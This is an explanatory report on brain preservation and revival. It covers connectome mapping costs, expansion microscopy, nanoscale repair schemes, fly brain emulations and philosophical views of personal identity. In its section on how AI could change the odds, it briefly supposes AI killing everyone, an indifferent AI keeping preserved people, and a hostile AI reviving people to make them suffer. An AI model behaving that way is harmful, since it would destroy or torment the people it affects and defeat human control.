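The worm's map combined images from several animals. The FlyWire project, whose members began proofreading in 2019, produced the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the current record, a map of a male fly with 125 million synaptic connections. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. *Autoproof* (2025) cites an estimate of 50 to 100 person-years of proofreading for a reconstruction on this scale. It also describes software that did the equivalent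 of four person-years of that work on the male fly.

The maps of the mouse and human samples are much less finished than those of the flies. The Allen Institute, which sliced and imaged the mouse tissue, reports that it contains 523 million synapses and four kilometres of axons. Global Village Space's *Neuroscientists unveil the most detailed map of a mammalian brain ever created* puts the number of slices at over 25,000. But people have fully checked only about 2% of the neurons. The human sample, which surgeons removed while treating a patient's epilepsy, contains about 150 million synapses. Experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron, even though they could not follow most of its branches to their ends because the branches left the sample.

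A larval zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate with a complete, proofread brain map. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a preliminary dataset covering both the electrical activity and the neural structure of a single fish's brain. They still describe mapping all the neurons in a human brain as "not yet possible".

Some researchers are also moving away from imaging ever larger brains. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the female fly map. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that he now wants to image smaller samples for researchers who lack the equipment. This work could show how individuals differ, which matters for preserving a person, but it won't by itself produce a scanner for a whole human brain.

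### What a mouse brain would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the work would need twenty electron microscopes running for about five years, which would cost $200–300 million and produce about 500 petabytes of data. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

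Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, or roughly three hours per neuron. A large neuron from the mouse cortex can take 40 hours or more, so the estimate is realistic only if most neurons take much less time.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm mapped to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Mouse neurons are larger and more intricate, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the full cost would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

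*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli et al., 2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a mouse brain would cost $70 million and a human brain $86 billion. But the trend combines data from different species and methods, so falling costs for worms, flies and fish may not predict the cost for human neurons.

Better software has already changed the mouse estimate. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, which starts with small fragments of neurons and generates possible ways to join them. A neural network then checks whether each combined shape looks like a real neuron. On high-quality images of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER let people proofread up to 84 times as much tissue per hour as earlier estimates had assumed.

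In *MoGen*, Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026) cut PATHFINDER's remaining errors by 4.4%. They trained a model on fragments of real mouse neurons until it could generate convincing artificial ones, then used millions of these to train the network that judges shapes. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) say the improvement would save 157 person-years of proofreading for a whole mouse brain.

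If the work is proportional to the number of errors, that saving implies a total of about 3,600 person-years (157 ÷ 0.044). Calculating from proofreading speed gives almost the same total. Schons reports that PATHFINDER allows proofreading at 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour, so a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 years of full-time work. Both figures depend on PATHFINDER working as well across the whole brain as it did in one sample of cortex.

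At the rate Wellcome's figures imply, 3,600 person-years would cost roughly $250–750 million, far less than $7–21 billion. Schons is more optimistic and thinks new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That would require software to do nearly all the proofreading.

People's corrections can help achieve this by showing the software what it got wrong. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) released 716,485 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly data for training such software. They still call proofreading the slowest step.

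### Scaling up to a human brain

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,400 times the volume. The following estimates assume a volume of 1.2 million cubic millimetres and voxels 10 nanometres wide:

- Voxels: 1.2 million × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10²¹.
- Data: at two bytes per voxel, 2.4 zettabytes. Scaling up from the human sample in the table gives 1.6 zettabytes.
- Microscope time: the fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and average at most about 200 million voxels per second, or 6.3 × 10¹⁵ per year. A human brain would take 190,000 microscope-years. Scaling up from Wellcome's mouse estimate gives 240,000.
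- Proofreading: 3,600 person-years × 2,400 = 8.6 million person-years.

Storing the data may be the easiest part. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that compresses such images 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace. This would reduce 2.4 zettabytes to about 19 exabytes, a large amount that the biggest technology companies could conceivably store.

Finishing the imaging in ten years would take 19,000 to 24,000 microscopes. One advanced instrument costs between $500,000 and $10 million, and maintaining it costs about as much again every three to five years. The imaging alone would cost $480–720 billion by Wellcome's figures.

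Proofreading would be harder still, taking a hundred thousand people 86 years of full-time work. A human connectome is therefore out of reach until software makes so few errors that people only have to check samples of its work.

Schons assumes this will happen and estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that. He multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000, but imaging cost depends on volume, so a factor of 2,400 would be better.

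The cost of later scans matters most for cryonics, because every preserved person would need their own. At $20 billion each, scanning the roughly 600 people placed in storage by 2024 would cost $12 trillion. The scans can be delayed until the price falls, as long as someone keeps the preserved people cold.

### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy reveals finer detail in brain tissue by making the tissue bigger, so researchers don't need a more powerful microscope. They soak a thin section of fixed tissue in chemicals that form a gel and attach the tissue's proteins to it. They then loosen the proteins and add water. The gel swells evenly and pulls the proteins apart while keeping their arrangement. Repeating the process can expand tissue 16-fold or more. An ordinary light microscope that resolves 250 nanometres can then show details that were originally about 16 nanometres wide.

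A 16-fold expansion in every direction also increases the tissue's volume about 4,100 times, so a human brain would become nearly 5,000 litres of gel. Technicians would have to expand and image the brain in thousands of thin sections.

Tavakoli and colleagues showed in 2025 that this method, which they call LICONN, can trace neurons in mouse brain tissue about as accurately as electron microscopy. Their microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain, more than four times as long as one of the best electron microscopes. But LICONN's microscopes are far cheaper, and faster ones already exist for other purposes.

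The biggest advantage of expansion microscopy for brain preservation is that it can show specific molecules. Electron microscope images reveal little about which receptors or ion channels a neuron has. In expanded tissue, Tavakoli and colleagues used fluorescent antibodies to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. They also labelled gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells and are hard to find with electron microscopy. A scan like this could supply some of the molecular detail that a plain wiring diagram omits.

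Each extra label usually requires another round of staining or imaging, and nobody knows how many labels an emulation would need. Tavakoli and colleagues trained software to predict where some labels would appear from the structure alone, which could reduce the number of rounds. These predictions will be least reliable where a person's brain differs from those in the training data.

### Barcodes for neurons

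Labels could also make neurons easier to trace. The nonprofit E11 Bio uses viruses to give neurons genes for random combinations of proteins, giving each neuron its own "barcode". If the software loses an axon at a damaged slice, it can look for the same barcode on the other side. In a pilot study in mouse hippocampus, E11 Bio (2025) combined barcodes with expansion microscopy and machine learning.

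A barcode made from 25 proteins, each present or absent, has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible combinations. A human brain has far more neurons than that, and many of them would share a barcode. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about 10 million neurons would have the same barcode as a neuron they connect to, but software could usually tell them apart by their positions.

Like protein recorders, barcodes would require gene therapy throughout the brain before death, so they can't help people already in storage. The best viruses doctors could inject into the blood to deliver the genes currently reach only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

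### Expanding banked human brains

Most research on expansion microscopy uses fresh, carefully fixed tissue from laboratory animals. *Expansion microscopy of banked brain tissue* (McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on tissue from six human and two dog brains preserved between 40 minutes and 91 hours after death. All eight samples expanded 15- to 17.7-fold, and the synapses were easy to see.

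The nerve fibres between the synapses were much harder to follow. The researchers chose 50 synapses at random in each of two samples from the same person, a 78-year-old man whose brain they had preserved 4.25 hours after death. They examined one sample with expansion microscopy and the other with electron microscopy, and tried to trace the fibres on both sides of each synapse. Each image stack was only 5 to 6 micrometres deep.

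| Method | Fibres traced through the whole stack | Average distance traced |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion microscopy | 1 of 100 | 0.89 micrometres |
| Electron microscopy | 6 of 100 | 1.10 micrometres |

The images contained many empty-looking spaces, which were larger and more common in brains preserved later. Electron microscopy stains fats, so a space could look empty if its fats had broken down, even if it still held proteins. The researchers had hoped that expansion microscopy would reveal proteins in some of these spaces, but both methods showed similar gaps. The gaps were also present before expansion, so the swelling had not caused them.

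This is bad news for brains preserved hours after death, though the evidence comes from one small region of one donor's brain. Several of the researchers have worked for Sparks Brain Preservation, so they had no obvious motive to make the results look worse. Some fibres may still be there but too faint to see, and a better stain might reveal them.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that proteins called protocadherins might help match nerve fibres across the gaps. Neurons make different combinations of these proteins, which help a neuron recognise its own branches. If a scanner could read the combinations, they would act as barcodes, with no need for gene therapy. The researchers detected protocadherins in the 78-year-old's nerve fibres, but their antibody labelled a whole family of these proteins at once. To match the two ends of a broken fibre, they would need a separate label for each type,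 and the right proteins would have to survive on both sides of the break.

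## Repairing the tissue or emulating the mind

A scan produces only a map of a brain. To bring the person back, future technicians would have to repair the preserved tissue until it worked again, or turn the map into a computer model that behaves as the brain did. Repair would require machines nobody has built. Researchers have built simple models of worm and fly brains, but nobody has shown that such a model keeps what a particular animal had learned.

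### Merkle's repair machines

Ralph Merkle set out a scheme for repair in *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992) and expanded it two years later. He wanted to know whether the laws of physics rule repair out, so he analysed the simplest powerful method he could find, not the one he expected people to use. His machines are robots smaller than a bacterium, with arms about 100 nanometres long that hold molecules and control where they react. They would work outside the brain, where space and heat are not a problem, in three phases:

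1. Analysis. Machines split the frozen brain in half, then split the halves, and so on until each piece is small enough for one machine. They record the type, position and orientation of every large molecule as they take the piece apart.
2. Inference. A computer works out from this record what the tissue was like before illness, death and freezing damaged it.
3. Rebuilding. Machines put the molecules into their corrected positions, possibly while the tissue is still cold, and then warm it. They can use the original molecules if the person would have wanted that.

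Merkle counts about 1.2 × 10²¹ protein molecules in a brain and 2 × 10²³ lipids, the fats that form membranes. A cell takes about 10 seconds to build a typical protein. He allows ten times as long to analyse, repair and move each one, and one second for each lipid:

(1.2 × 10²¹ × 100) + (2 × 10²³ × 1) = 3.2 × 10²³ machine-seconds

To finish in about three years would take 3.2 × 10¹⁵ machines, weighing between 5 and 53 grams in total. The estimate could be badly wrong without ruining the scheme, because ten thousand times as much machinery would still weigh at most about half a tonne.

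The record of the molecules would take up about 10²⁵ bits, some 500 times as much as an electron microscope scan of the whole brain. Merkle allows 10³⁷ logic operations for the inference, which he compares to ten trillion human brains working for three years. This would use 10¹⁵ joules, or about 10 megawatts over the three years. He expects cheap solar power to bring the electricity cost below $10,000, though at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it would be about $28 million. Each operation could use only a thirtieth of the minimum energy for erasing a bit, so nearly all of the computing would have to be reversible.

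Several parts of the scheme have some experimental basis:

| Task | What researchers have done | What nobody has done |
|---|---|---|
| Split frozen tissue | Fractured small samples cleanly to study membranes and synapses | Divided a whole brain into microscopic pieces and kept track of them |
| Identify molecules | Used antibodies to recognise particular proteins, and probes to image surfaces in nanometre detail | Identified every molecule in a piece of tissue |
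| Position molecules | Placed single xenon atoms on a nickel surface at −269 °C | Built or repaired a protein this way |
| Infer the healthy state | Estimated the computing power | Written a program that does it |

The inference is the hardest part to assess. Merkle thinks freezing is unlikely to destroy memories because each bit of long-term memory probably involves tens of thousands of molecules, so some trace should remain. But if two different brains could have ended up as the same damaged tissue, no amount of computing can determine which one the tissue came from. Researchers could not follow some nerve fibres in the 78-year-old donor's brain, which suggests how difficult this inference could be.

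### Why a fixed brain needs more repair

In well-vitrified tissue, many molecules still work. German and colleagues' mouse brain slices began signalling again after the researchers simply warmed them and washed out the cryoprotectant. If a human brain were preserved this well, repair machines could travel through its blood vessels, mend cracks and poisoned cells, and leave the rest alone.

In a chemically fixed brain, the machines would have to repair every cell before any region could function. The crosslinking reactions are reversible in principle, but even one crosslink for every ten proteins would leave the machines more than 10²⁰ to undo. They would also have to correct the proteins' shapes and restore the distribution of ions.

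In Merkle's scheme, though, fixation would add little work, because the machines take apart and rebuild every molecule anyway. He even suggests fixing the brain before adding cryoprotectant, if the fixative doesn't block the circulation. Vitrification's advantage for repair is therefore greatest for patients preserved under excellent conditions, because someone with hours of ischemia and ice in the brain might need a complete rebuild even without fixation.

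### What a connectome leaves out

Repair has a major advantage over emulation because it doesn't require anyone to understand how the brain works. A repaired neuron behaves like a neuron because of its own chemistry, whereas someone has to program a computer model with the rules that neurons follow.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how researchers turn a map of a fly's brain into a model. They usually start with a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, whose voltage follows a rule such as

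τ dV/dt = V_rest − V + I

where *V* is the voltage, *V_rest* is its resting value, *I* is the combined effect of the inputs, and *τ* sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

The connectome shows how many synapses join each pair of neurons, but not how strong they are, how long their signals take, or how readily each neuron fires. Philip Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps in the simplest possible way in a 2024 model of the fly brain. They gave every neuron the same threshold and the same *τ*, and set the strength of each connection to

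w_ij = g × s_j × A_ij

where *A_ij* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and *s_j* is +1 if *j* excites other neurons or −1 if it inhibits them. The constant *g* is the same for the whole brain, and the researchers found it by trial and error. Ten weak synapses and ten strong ones therefore count the same.

Other researchers fit the missing values instead. Lappalainen and colleagues built a model from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and adjusted the missing values until it could perform a visual task. The model then predicted how real neurons respond to motion. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that many different sets of values can fit the same recordings. To choose between them, researchers need to stimulate or silence neurons and see what changes.

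Some omissions are harder to fix with a more accurate constant. Most models leave out hormones, learning and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, for example when an animal is hungry or afraid.

### What worm and fly models reproduce

Models based on the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* can now reproduce specific behaviours, such as crawling. One of the most advanced, BAAIWorm, can't learn because its synapses don't change.

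Shiu's fly model did surprisingly well for something so crude. Activating its sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that drive feeding, and activating touch-sensing neurons on the antennae activated those that drive grooming. This is good evidence that wiring alone can predict some behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about human memory, because wiring varies little from one fly's brain to another and, as Mineault notes, learning matters less in a fly's brain than in a mammal's cortex.

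### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The company's video showed a virtual fly following taste cues towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and then eating.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how it worked. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passed signals from the virtual senses to Shiu's brain model, then used the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, to control a simulated fly body. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. The behaviour had several origins:

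| Part of the behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|
| Sugar triggers feeding; dust triggers grooming | The fly's wiring, in Shiu's simplified model |
| Which neurons control turning, speed and grooming | Earlier experiments on real flies |
| How strongly those neurons affect the body | Values chosen by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |

The fly's visual neurons also responded to the virtual world, but the company calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

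Two weeks later, the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her team answered with *The digital sphinx*, which joined a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network by trial and error, using deep reinforcement learning, to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs.

In *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Training produced the walk, though accounts of the method differ. The Transmitter reports that Eon, too, used deep reinforcement learning, while the company describes imitation learning. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

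Reviewers for the journal *eLife* agreed that the criticism of Eon was justified, but pointed out that Brunton's team had not tested the sphinx with a random or scrambled network in place of the worm's. The worm's neurons can produce rhythms for crawling, which might have helped the fly walk.

The criticism is right about walking but applies less to feeding and grooming, which the 2024 model had already linked to the correct sensory neurons without a body. Eon gave that model a body but added little evidence that wiring is enough, and the company says its results don't prove this. A better test would be to scramble the wiring and see which behaviours disappear, or to compare the effects of silencing the same neuron in the model and in living flies.

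More demonstrations followed when researchers released the male fly's connectome, including a virtual fly that played the video game *Beat Saber*. Its creator acknowledged that it had learned only one track and made little use of what it saw. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports stable movement across several tasks with a controller built from a whole fly connectome, but this controller, too, was trained by reinforcement learning.

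### Hendricks's objection and Hayworth's reply

Michael Hendricks, the McGill neuroscientist who called revival a false hope, studies the worm *C. elegans*. In a 2015 article for *MIT Technology Review*, he argued that knowing which neurons connect is "not sufficient to simulate, let alone replicate, a nervous system". Researchers had known the worm's wiring for 30 years and still could not simulate the worm. A wiring map shows which neurons may influence which others, but little about how they do so.

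Hayworth replied in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article* that nobody would use the map alone. Decades of experiments on other brains would show how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and the map would show how one person's neurons were connected. He argued that researchers already know enough about the retina to tell from its wiring which output cells respond to light and which to darkness in the centre of their field of view. He also compared a brain to an artificial neural network, which can still work with imprecisely copied connection strengths.

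Hendricks answered in the comments that they agreed about most things, including that simulating a worm was possible in principle. But he described one kind of learning that might not show up in a map. When a worm learns to avoid a taste, a particular form of insulin receptor moves to certain synapses. He knew of no evidence that the wiring or the shape of the synapses changed, though nobody had checked with an electron microscope.

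Aurelia Song thought the two men were using "connectome" in different senses. Hendricks meant a diagram of which neurons connect, while Hayworth meant everything an expert could infer from detailed images, including each neuron's type and each synapse's size.

This clears up only part of the dispute. Researchers can study other brains to learn how a type of neuron normally behaves, as Hayworth says, but not to learn what one person's experiences changed. If the worm's receptors move without leaving any visible trace, even Hayworth's richer connectome would miss the memory. But the memory might still be in the preserved tissue, because fixation holds most proteins in place, and a scan that labelled the receptors could find it. Hendricks's example is therefore a stronger objection to relying on electron microscopy than to preserving brains.

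Biostasis' *Cryonics is not Mind Uploading* adds that Hendricks's argument about simulation doesn't apply to people who hope to have their original brain repaired. That is true, but technicians would still need to know where any displaced receptors belonged.

Hendricks and Hayworth both opposed selling cryonics in 2015, and Hendricks compared it to selling tickets to Mars. Song, who wants to start now, supports the comparison with stored DNA with a real example. The San Diego Frozen Zoo began storing cells from endangered animals in 1975, before anyone had cloned a mammal, and researchers are now beginning to use the samples. But the zoo's founder already had direct evidence that frozen cells could survive, whereas nobody has recovered a memory from a preserved human brain.

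### Running a human brain

Computers can already simulate networks approaching the size of a human brain, but only with very simple neurons. A more realistic model might divide each neuron into five compartments and track its ion channels. Running it in real time would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second, 98% of them for synapses. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 67 trillion such calculations per second, so the model would need about 200,000 H100s.

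Software can do fewer calculations by skipping idle synapses, but it still has to store them. If each of 100 trillion synapses takes 30 bytes, the model needs 3 petabytes, which would fill the memory of about 37,500 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore see memory and the speed of communication between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware limits for large brains.

The bigger problem is that, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody knows which details a faithful emulation needs. The candidates include individual proteins, glial cells, neuromodulators and the direct electrical connections between neurons. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to test whether an emulation is faithful. The report recommends answering these questions first in worms, fish and flies, by collecting structure, activity and molecular data from the same animals. It estimates that fewer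 than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

A revived person would also need to keep learning. An emulation whose synapses never changed in strength might recall its childhood but could not form new long-term memories. The rules for how synapses change are hard to discover because researchers need to follow the same synapses for hours or days, and the most detailed imaging methods destroy the tissue. If the rules were slightly wrong, the person might seem normal at first and then gradually change, as people sometimes do on a drug that affects mood or memory.

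### How AI could change the odds

Neuroscientists' median guess for the first human emulation was 2125, but an AI far more capable than human researchers could make it happen sooner. Supporters of Nectome argue that revival might come closer to 2050 than to 2350. In that case, young and healthy people might never need preservation, while those who are old or terminally ill could die a few years before a cure, and preservation would let them reach it.

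Such an AI might do all the proofreading and design better models, but it could not recover information that was already lost, and machines would still have to slice, stain and image real tissue. Because scanning destroys the brain, a careful team would test the whole process on mice before risking a person. This would probably take at least six months if everything worked the first time, and quite possibly more than a year.

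The same supporters accept that AI might instead kill everyone, including the people in storage. They reply that this would also defeat most other long-term plans, such as going to school or writing a novel, and that people sensibly make such plans anyway. They also suggest, without much hope, that an AI indifferent to human welfare might keep preserved people to learn about history or to trade with aliens, since storing them would take few resources.

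A less extreme disaster, such as a war or a collapse of supply chains, could also end storage by stopping deliveries of liquid nitrogen or cutting off the electricity. Nectome's supporters see this as a reason to prefer fixation, because a fixed body can survive a period of warmth and might even keep in Arctic permafrost. If AI progress slows, the preserved would have to wait longer and depend on ordinary institutions to look after them.

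Faster progress would therefore shorten the wait but not necessarily make it safer, because the technology that could revive people might also destroy the organisations that store them. Some people also worry that a hostile government or AI might revive them to make them suffer, and someone who takes that risk seriously may consider cremation safer than preservation.

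## Whether the restored person would be the same person

If the repair or the emulation works, someone will wake up with a dead person's memories and character. They will say that they survived, but a perfect copy of that person would say the same. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of 22 people who work in the field, found them divided over whether an emulation would be genuine revival. One respondent wrote that "identity is as identity does", and that a faithful emulation of someone who had looked forward to being emulated would by definition be enthusiastic about it.

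Philosophers distinguish two kinds of sameness. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike, or qualitatively identical, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball, or numerically identical to the white ball it used to be. Parfit (1984) uses this example in *Reasons and Persons* to explain that people thinking about their future usually care about numerical identity. Someone who expects marriage to make them a very different person doesn't expect it to kill them.

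### Five ways to come back

The answer may depend on how the person comes back. There are five main cases:

- Revived tissue: technicians repair the original brain and restart it.
- Scan and emulation: a scanner destroys the preserved brain, and a computer runs a model built from the scan.
- Old backup: the brain is lost, and a computer runs a copy saved some time before the person died.
- Live copy: a computer starts running the copy while the original person is still alive.
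- Gradual replacement: artificial neurons take over from living ones, a few at a time, until none of the originals is left.

Philosophers usually assume that each procedure works perfectly. This assumption is optimistic, especially for the old backup, but it separates the question of identity from the question of whether the copy is accurate.

### Parfit and the teletransporter

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, imagined a machine that destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell. It sends the information by radio to Mars, where another machine builds a replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button on Earth and even has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. People disagree about whether Parfit has travelled to Mars or died.

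On the psychological view of identity, he has travelled. The philosopher John Locke had suggested that a person is whoever remembers the earlier person's experiences. That can't be right as it stands, because people forget things they did. Parfit could not remember putting on his shirt that morning. He therefore defined two relations:

- Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory, a lasting belief, or an intention that the person later carries out. It is strong if there are at least half as many links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next.
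- Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

A woman of 60 may remember almost nothing from when she was ten, but she is continuous with that child because each day of her life was strongly connected to the next.

People who accept this view still disagree about what has to cause the continuity. On the narrow version, it must be the normal cause, the continued existence of the brain, while on the wide version any reliable cause will do, including a scanner. Parfit thought the choice hardly mattered. He compared continuity with an abnormal cause to an artificial eye that gives a blind person normal visual experiences. Even if this didn't count as seeing, he thought it would be just as good. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because causes do matter for some things, such as a friend's praise, which is worth less if someone paid for it.

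Parfit claimed, more radically, that identity is not what matters. He thought a person's existence consists only of a brain, a body, and a series of connected physical and mental events, with no further fact about who the person is. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later a few members start one with the same name and rules. There may be no answer to whether it is the same club, but someone who knows what the members did knows everything there is to know.

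To show that people are like clubs in this respect, Parfit imagined surgeons replacing some of his cells with exact duplicates. He clearly survives if they replace 1%, and the result is the replica on Mars if they replace 100%. Anyone who thinks the replica is someone else has to accept either that Parfit dies at some critical percentage or that, for some percentages in between, the question of whether he survives has no answer. No experiment could find the critical percentage, because whoever woke up would think he was Parfit.

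Parfit concluded that being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival". He later put this the other way round in *A Response* (1987), saying that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. He admitted that this is hard to believe, and that his old belief came back whenever he forgot the arguments.

### Brains, animals and closest continuers

Other philosophers think survival requires a particular physical thing to continue to exist. On the same-brain view, a person survives only if enough of their original brain remains to be the brain of a living person. Many who hold this view also require the brain to keep supporting the person's mental life. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, calls this combination, the narrow version of the psychological view, arguably the standard view of personal identity.

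Animalists think that each person is a biological organism. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson argues that an organism can replace all its matter over the years but not all at once, and that nobody can move an organism, such as a dog, by sending information. The organism stays where it was, whether or not the scan harms it. On this view, a computer could not be the person who was scanned, because that person was once an embryo and the computer never was.

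Supporters of brain preservation sometimes treat such doubts as superstition. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, an essay from the Brain Preservation Foundation, describes people in 2110 concluding that their grandparents died because they could not accept that they were physical machines. The accusation is unfair to animalists such as Olson, who rejects uploading because he thinks people are physical things.

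Animalism also poses a problem for cryonics clients who store only their heads or brains. Weber notes that, on the standard version, an organism can survive without its brain. The client would then seem to be the body that was cremated, and a person with the revived brain in a new body would be somebody else. Some animalists avoid this result by arguing that the organism survives as long as its brain does.

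Two other theories were designed to handle copies. Under closest-continuer theories, of which Robert Nozick's is the best known, a person survives as the later being most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough. Under Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity, published in 2015, a person continues wherever their psychological structure continues, even in two places at once.

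| Case | Psychological continuity, any reliable cause | Same brain | Animalism | Closest continuer | Branching identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revived tissue | Survives | Survives | Survives if the organism does | Survives | Survives |
| Scan and emulation | Survives | Dies | Dies | Survives | Survives |
| Old backup | Disputed | Dies | Dies | Probably survives | One branch dies, another continues |
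| Live copy | Identity unclear; for Parfit, what matters is preserved | Original survives; copy is someone else | Original survives; copy is someone else | Original survives; copy is someone else | Continues as both |
| Gradual replacement | Survives | Survives if the result counts as the same brain | May survive if the new parts stay in the body | Survives | Survives |

Philosophers have not reached a consensus on personal identity. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% favoured a psychological view, 17% a biological view, and 12% the view that identity is a further fact. Asked whether a person would survive teletransportation, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Among those with a psychological view, 67% leaned towards survival, compared with 12% of those with a biological view.

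### The duplication objection

The hardest case for people who hope to survive as an emulation is a copy made while the original stays alive. Chalmers imagines a scanner that copies a man called Dave without harming him, leaving BioDave in the original body and DigiDave in a computer. The natural view is that BioDave is still Dave, with his house and his friends, and that DigiDave is someone new. But if DigiDave isn't Dave when the original survives, it is hard to see why destroying the original would make him Dave.

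A closest-continuer theorist can answer that DigiDave is Dave only when nobody has a better claim to be Dave. But a person's survival then depends on what happens to someone else. Chalmers describes a case that could arise in cryonics, in which technicians first make emulations from a preserved brain and later revive the brain itself. On this theory, an emulation might live for ten years as Dave and then stop being Dave because the original brain was revived elsewhere.

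Others add a rule against branching, which says that a person survives only if no more than one later person is psychologically continuous with them. Olson points out that a physically harmless brain scan would then end the original person's existence if it were used to make a copy, because neither of the two resulting people would be him. Under this rule, if Martians secretly copied Olson's brain today, he would cease to exist and nobody would notice. This is a strong reason to reject the rule, at least if survival is what people should care about.

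A third answer is to accept that a person can divide. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit draws on patients whose surgeons cut the fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In a simplified version of the tests, a patient looks at a screen with a red left half and a blue right half. Asked to name the only colour they can see, they write "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other. If consciousness can divide within one skull, the idea that a life could continue in two places is less strange. Parfit also imagined the two halves of one person's brain living on in separate bodies. He concluded that the person would have what matters in survival twice over, even though neither successor would be numerically identical to the original. Parfit didn't discuss uploading, but Chalmers points out that an optimist could take the same view of Dave.

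Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best reply, and Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, defends a similar view for copies made while the original is awake. This view doesn't settle who would own the original person's property. Critics of Cerullo also doubt that branching identity explains anything that Parfit's account does not.

Some philosophers compare a person to a novel like *Moby-Dick*, which still exists after one copy is burned. Mark Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, concedes that uploading loses the particular copy (the "token") but argues that preserving the pattern (the "type") may be worth that loss. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this kind, which would contradict the leading theories of identity. Olson objects that people fall asleep and change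 their minds, while abstract patterns don't do anything. A particular instance of a pattern can change, but two instances are two separate things, so the original problem returns.

Olson also asks what would distinguish reviving a person from copying them. Suppose someone had scanned Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain shortly before his death in 1951. A British society wants to question a replica, because it would be cruel to interrogate the man himself. An Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself to attract tourists. Both societies would program a computer in the same way. If emulation is survival, there seems to be no difference between the original and a replica, which Olson finds absurd.

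Parfit could reply that the two societies are describing one event in two ways. The example is therefore much more persuasive to someone who already believes there is a further fact about who wakes up. Olson thinks the problems with copies are only symptoms of the real obstacle, which is the lack of any continuing matter.

Olson's best challenge to Parfit is a thought experiment in which kidnappers copy Olson's brain without harming it, then torture either him or the copy, whichever he chooses. If copying preserves what matters, a selfish person should be indifferent. Olson would much rather they tortured the copy, and suspects that nearly everyone would agree. Parfit would not be surprised, because he thinks most people hold false beliefs about themselves. Olson admits that his reaction could be mistaken, but anyone who shares it has a reason to hesitate before a destructive scan.

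### Saved on Monday, dead on Friday

Imagine a woman makes a complete backup of her brain on Monday night. On Friday she dies in a crash that destroys her brain, and a computer then starts running the backup. The restored woman remembers going to bed on Monday but nothing after that.

She has no memory of the four days. If she made peace with her sister on Wednesday, only the sister remembers it. She could have written a letter to her restored self, but reading about the reconciliation would not be the same as remembering it. Parfit gives the example of a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. His companion later tells him what he shouted just before he fell, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing himself shout it. His belief is true, but he got it from his companion.

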